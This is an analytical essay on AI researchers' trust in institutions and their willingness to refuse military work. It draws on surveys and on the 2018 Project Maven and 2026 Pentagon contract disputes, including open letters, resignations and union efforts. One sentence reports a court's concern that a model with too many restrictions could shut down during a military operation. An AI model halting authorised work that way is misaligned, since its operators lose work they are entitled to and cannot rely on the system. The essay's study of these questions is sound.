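Whom researchers trust matters partly because few people can do machine learning research at a high level, and companies, universities and governments compete to hire them. Researchers can therefore choose employers whose values they share, turn down projects, sign petitions or leave. They also have some public authority, because politicians and journalists rely on experts to explain what AI can do. Zhang and colleagues conclude that, for both reasons, differences in trust between tech companies could matter a great deal. An institution that researchers distrust should find it harder to recruit them or win their cooperation, and they may publicly oppose it.

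This is a practical claim that events can test. Zhang and colleagues don't argue for the stronger claim that the bodies researchers trust most ought to govern AI, and their data could not establish it. When they asked about trust, they took an organisation's power for granted, and did not ask whom it should answer to or whether the people affected would accept its authority.

Even the practical claim has limits. Facebook's trust rating was only 0.58 in 2019, yet it ran one of the best-known AI laboratories in industry. Good pay, computing power and interesting colleagues can evidently outweigh a poor opinion of the employer, or at least of its owners.

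### Would researchers do military work?

Military work is a good test because respondents gave militaries low trust ratings and also said what they would do if their own organisation took it on. Each respondent saw two of three applications, chosen at random, and said whether they supported or opposed researchers in their country working on them for its military or intelligence agencies.

| | Lethal autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
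|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly opposed | 58% | 20% | 6% |
| Strongly or somewhat opposed | 74% | 40% | 14% |
| Would resign or threaten to, among those opposed | 42% | 27% | 17.5% |
| Would resign or threaten to, among all asked | 31% | 11% | 2.5% |

(The second row is a calculation from the two rows below it.)

The two sets of resignation figures have different denominators. Only people who opposed an application went on to the question about what they would do. For lethal autonomous weapons, 42% of them chose "resign or threaten to resign". Since about 74% of everyone asked had opposed the work, the share of the whole group is

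0.74 × 0.42 = 0.31.

For an employer wondering how many staff it might lose, the relevant figure is the 31%, which is calculated by counting everyone who did not object as someone who would stay. Even that probably overestimates how many would leave, because threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. Also, most respondents were academics, few of whom can have expected their university to start developing autonomous weapons. More respondents supported milder actions, with 55% of all those asked saying they would avoid the project themselves and 45% saying they would sign a petition against it.

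Respondents rated their trust in their own countries' militaries at only 0.83 out of 3, yet on average they leaned slightly towards supporting military logistics work. A military that researchers distrust may therefore still get their help with its supply chains. The purpose of the work seems to matter at least as much as who pays for it.

Software engineers in the United States made a similar distinction. In *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 1,178 engineers and other technical staff drawn from large technology firms, defence contractors and the graduates of leading computer science departments. According to Edwards (2022) in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*, the survey took place between December 2020 and April 2021, and about a third of respondents at three large software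 companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI.

RAND's figure of a third is much lower than the 58% in the 2019 survey, but in some of RAND's lethal scenarios AI made a recommendation and a human decided. When the AI used lethal force unsupervised, 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable, according to CSET's comparison of the two organisations' surveys. That is close to the 74% who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons in 2019.

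The match shouldn't carry much weight, because only 1.1% of the people RAND contacted answered, and feeling uncomfortable about a weapon is different from refusing to work on it. Still, most of RAND's respondents were not pacifists. Edwards reports that nearly 90% thought military force was justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression.

### From Project Maven to the 2026 contracts

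In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Defense Department. Several resigned, and Google decided not to renew its contract. In the 2019 survey, 59% of respondents supported that decision and 9% opposed it. The question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns but gave no argument for keeping the contract, which may have raised support a little.

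Maven is the best evidence for the practical claim. It also worried people on the government side. Ryseff wrote in *Study Recruitment Plan*, the outline for RAND's survey, that protests at technology companies had directly affected the Defense Department. Google's staff changed what Google did, but the project carried on. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*.

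The change at Google did not last either. After Maven, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge from its public principles in February 2025, according to Nolan (2026) in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk", which it had previously done only to foreign firms. Employees of Anthropic's competitors Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to refuse the same demands. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* counted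 over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google, and by 10 March the total was close to 900. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

Both companies signed contracts with the Pentagon anyway. OpenAI signed within hours of Anthropic's negotiations collapsing. After staff protested and customers boycotted the company, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. It is hard to tell how much of his response was due to employees rather than customers.

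Google conceded less. Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter opposing its deal when the news leaked in April, and the number later reached about a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military. The agreement states that Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to comply.

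A former employee who had resigned over Maven attributed the failure in 2026 of a tactic that had worked in 2018 to layoffs, the closure of internal mailing lists where staff used to organise, and companies' hopes of replacing engineers with AI. The last reason bears directly on Zhang and colleagues' argument, which depends on researchers being scarce. If AI can do more of their work, threatening to leave gives them less leverage.

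Refusing the government had also become expensive. Anthropic says the Pentagon's designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon designated the company under two laws. A judge struck down one designation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld the other in September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Google's managers faced no comparable penalty when they gave up Maven.

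### What signatures and resignations can show

News reports from 2026 describe at least four people leaving Google over its military contracts. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) covers a director's departure in June, and *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) covers the departure of Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind safety researcher who had spent months urging stricter limits. Two more DeepMind researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, left in October. Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI's head of hardware and robotics, resigned over that company's Pentagon deal.

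That is a tiny number compared with the 31% who said in 2019 that they would resign or threaten to. Those respondents may still have meant what they said, because they were asked about their own organisation developing lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Google was supplying a general-purpose model under a contract that at least discouraged such use. People can also threaten to resign in private, or leave quietly for another job. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Liguori had worked on routing power through electricity grids. With general-purpose AI, people whose work has nothing to do with weapons may have to decide whether a contract elsewhere in the company concerns them, which the 2019 question did not cover.

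A letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", gives a rough idea of how many employees sign such things. Its signers asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that senior executives were among them, and Willison (2026) gives a later total of 1,324. An early count by Andrew Trask, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compared signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn:

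| | Signatures | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The employee numbers presumably include lawyers and sales staff, so the share of researchers who signed could be higher. Anthropic's staff were about five times as likely to sign as Google's. They may have been more worried or less afraid of annoying their employer, or the organisers may have known more people at Anthropic.

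The other 96% did not necessarily oppose the letter. In a survey reported in November 2026, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems, which goes further than the letter did. Some people who agree with a letter never see it, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that this had happened with the one against Google's Pentagon deal. Others are afraid to sign. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of interviews by the BBC, quotes Liguori as saying that people at Google feared retaliation and harm to their careers. Google told the BBC that its policies forbid retaliation and that staff have safe ways to raise concerns.

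The number of signatures is therefore roughly a minimum for how many staff at a few companies agreed. It provides very little evidence about researchers at universities, or at companies where nobody organised a letter. A survey can reach those people, which makes the 2019 survey better evidence of what researchers thought. But respondents risk nothing by answering a survey, so the letters are better evidence of what some researchers would risk.

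One objection to using trust ratings as a guide to policy is that people may distrust a government and still hold it responsible. CSET's survey found this combination among AI professionals. The 2019 respondents also rated the US government low, yet in 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked it for help. Most of the signers had not taken the 2019 survey, and some may have trusted the government. Still, a low rating is better read as a reason to ask what safeguards a government should work under than as a wish for it to stay out.

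Some of Google DeepMind's British staff are trying to win a formal right to object. On 12 November 2026, two unions applied for a recognition ballot to the Central Arbitration Committee, a UK government body that handles disputes over union recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). Steinhorn reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that the organisers want staff to be able to refuse projects on ethical grounds. Such a right would protect individuals better than an open letter does, although Google could still give the work to someone else.

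### What can the most trusted bodies do?

Zhang and colleagues observed that the scientific and international bodies researchers trusted most in 2019 had little part in managing AI. Perhaps researchers trusted them for that reason, since a scientific society has never had to choose between a safety test and a product launch.

Having little power can't fully explain why some actors were trusted more, though. The EU was already regulating technology companies in 2019 and scored 1.98, while Baidu had far less influence worldwide than Google and scored much lower. The survey also asked respondents to imagine every actor in a powerful position, which should have reduced the advantage of the powerless ones, though respondents still had no record of how those actors would use power.

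Repeating the survey could test whether researchers' trust in the EU has changed since it gained real power over AI. The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover. Some researchers might trust the EU more for using such powers, while others might think it was getting in their way.

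The new international scientific bodies have much weaker powers. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and write an annual assessment of the evidence, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. The panel cannot inspect a company or order it to test a model, and its remit excludes military AI, the area where respondents' objections were strongest.

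The International AI Safety Report works in a similar way. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts review research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce those risks, but the report makes no policy recommendations. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

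These limits may help both bodies keep researchers' trust and get experts from rival countries to work together, but they also leave every decision to governments and companies. Researchers in this position can act as the epistemic community that Zhang and colleagues had in mind only if someone with power takes their advice.

Foreign policy experts expect much of that power to go to companies. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its members and people at partner institutes abroad between April and June 2026, and received 362 responses. According to CFR's summary, three quarters expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that nearly 70% thought that, among nonstate actors, the leading AI companies would gain the most political leverage from AI.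 More than 80% expected the governance of AI to be fragmented.

If the forecasters are right, power is moving towards the kind of actor the 2019 respondents trusted only moderately, and away from the international bodies they preferred. But the forecast comes from a narrow group. Of those who gave their details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were 65 or older. Only 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research. The forecasters' answers are informed guesses about politics, and they did not say whether they would welcome the result.

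More than 70% of them thought that a binding treaty or a serious accident would make governance more coherent. They considered an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules. Researchers' trust in the UN would do little to bring about such an agreement, which depends on two governments that respondents rated 0.94 and 0.38 for trust.

### Should researchers' opinions count for more?

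Machine learning researchers are unelected, and the 2019 respondents were technically trained and overwhelmingly male. It isn't obvious why a government should give their view of the US military more weight than the American public's, which was twice as favourable.

One answer is that researchers know things the public doesn't, but that applies to only some of the issues. Anthropic defended its restrictions by arguing that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, a technical judgement that researchers are well placed to check. It also opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, a question on which engineers have no more authority than anyone else.

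Most of the trust ratings are closer to the second kind. Whether a military or a government would act in the public interest depends on its leaders, its incentives and the law, and a background in machine learning helps little in judging these. The ratings of technology companies may deserve more attention, because many researchers have worked at these companies or know people who do.

The appeals court's majority took seriously the government's worry that a model with too many restrictions could shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Altman complained more generally that it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Both are reasons for an elected government, rather than a company or its staff, to decide how a country defends itself. But neither obliges any particular researcher to help, since a person doesn't need a public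 mandate to turn down weapons work.

The question of a mandate would come up again if so many specialists refused at once that a government could not carry out its policy. That was unlikely in 2026. 王 lists seven companies besides Google that agreed to similar terms with the Pentagon.
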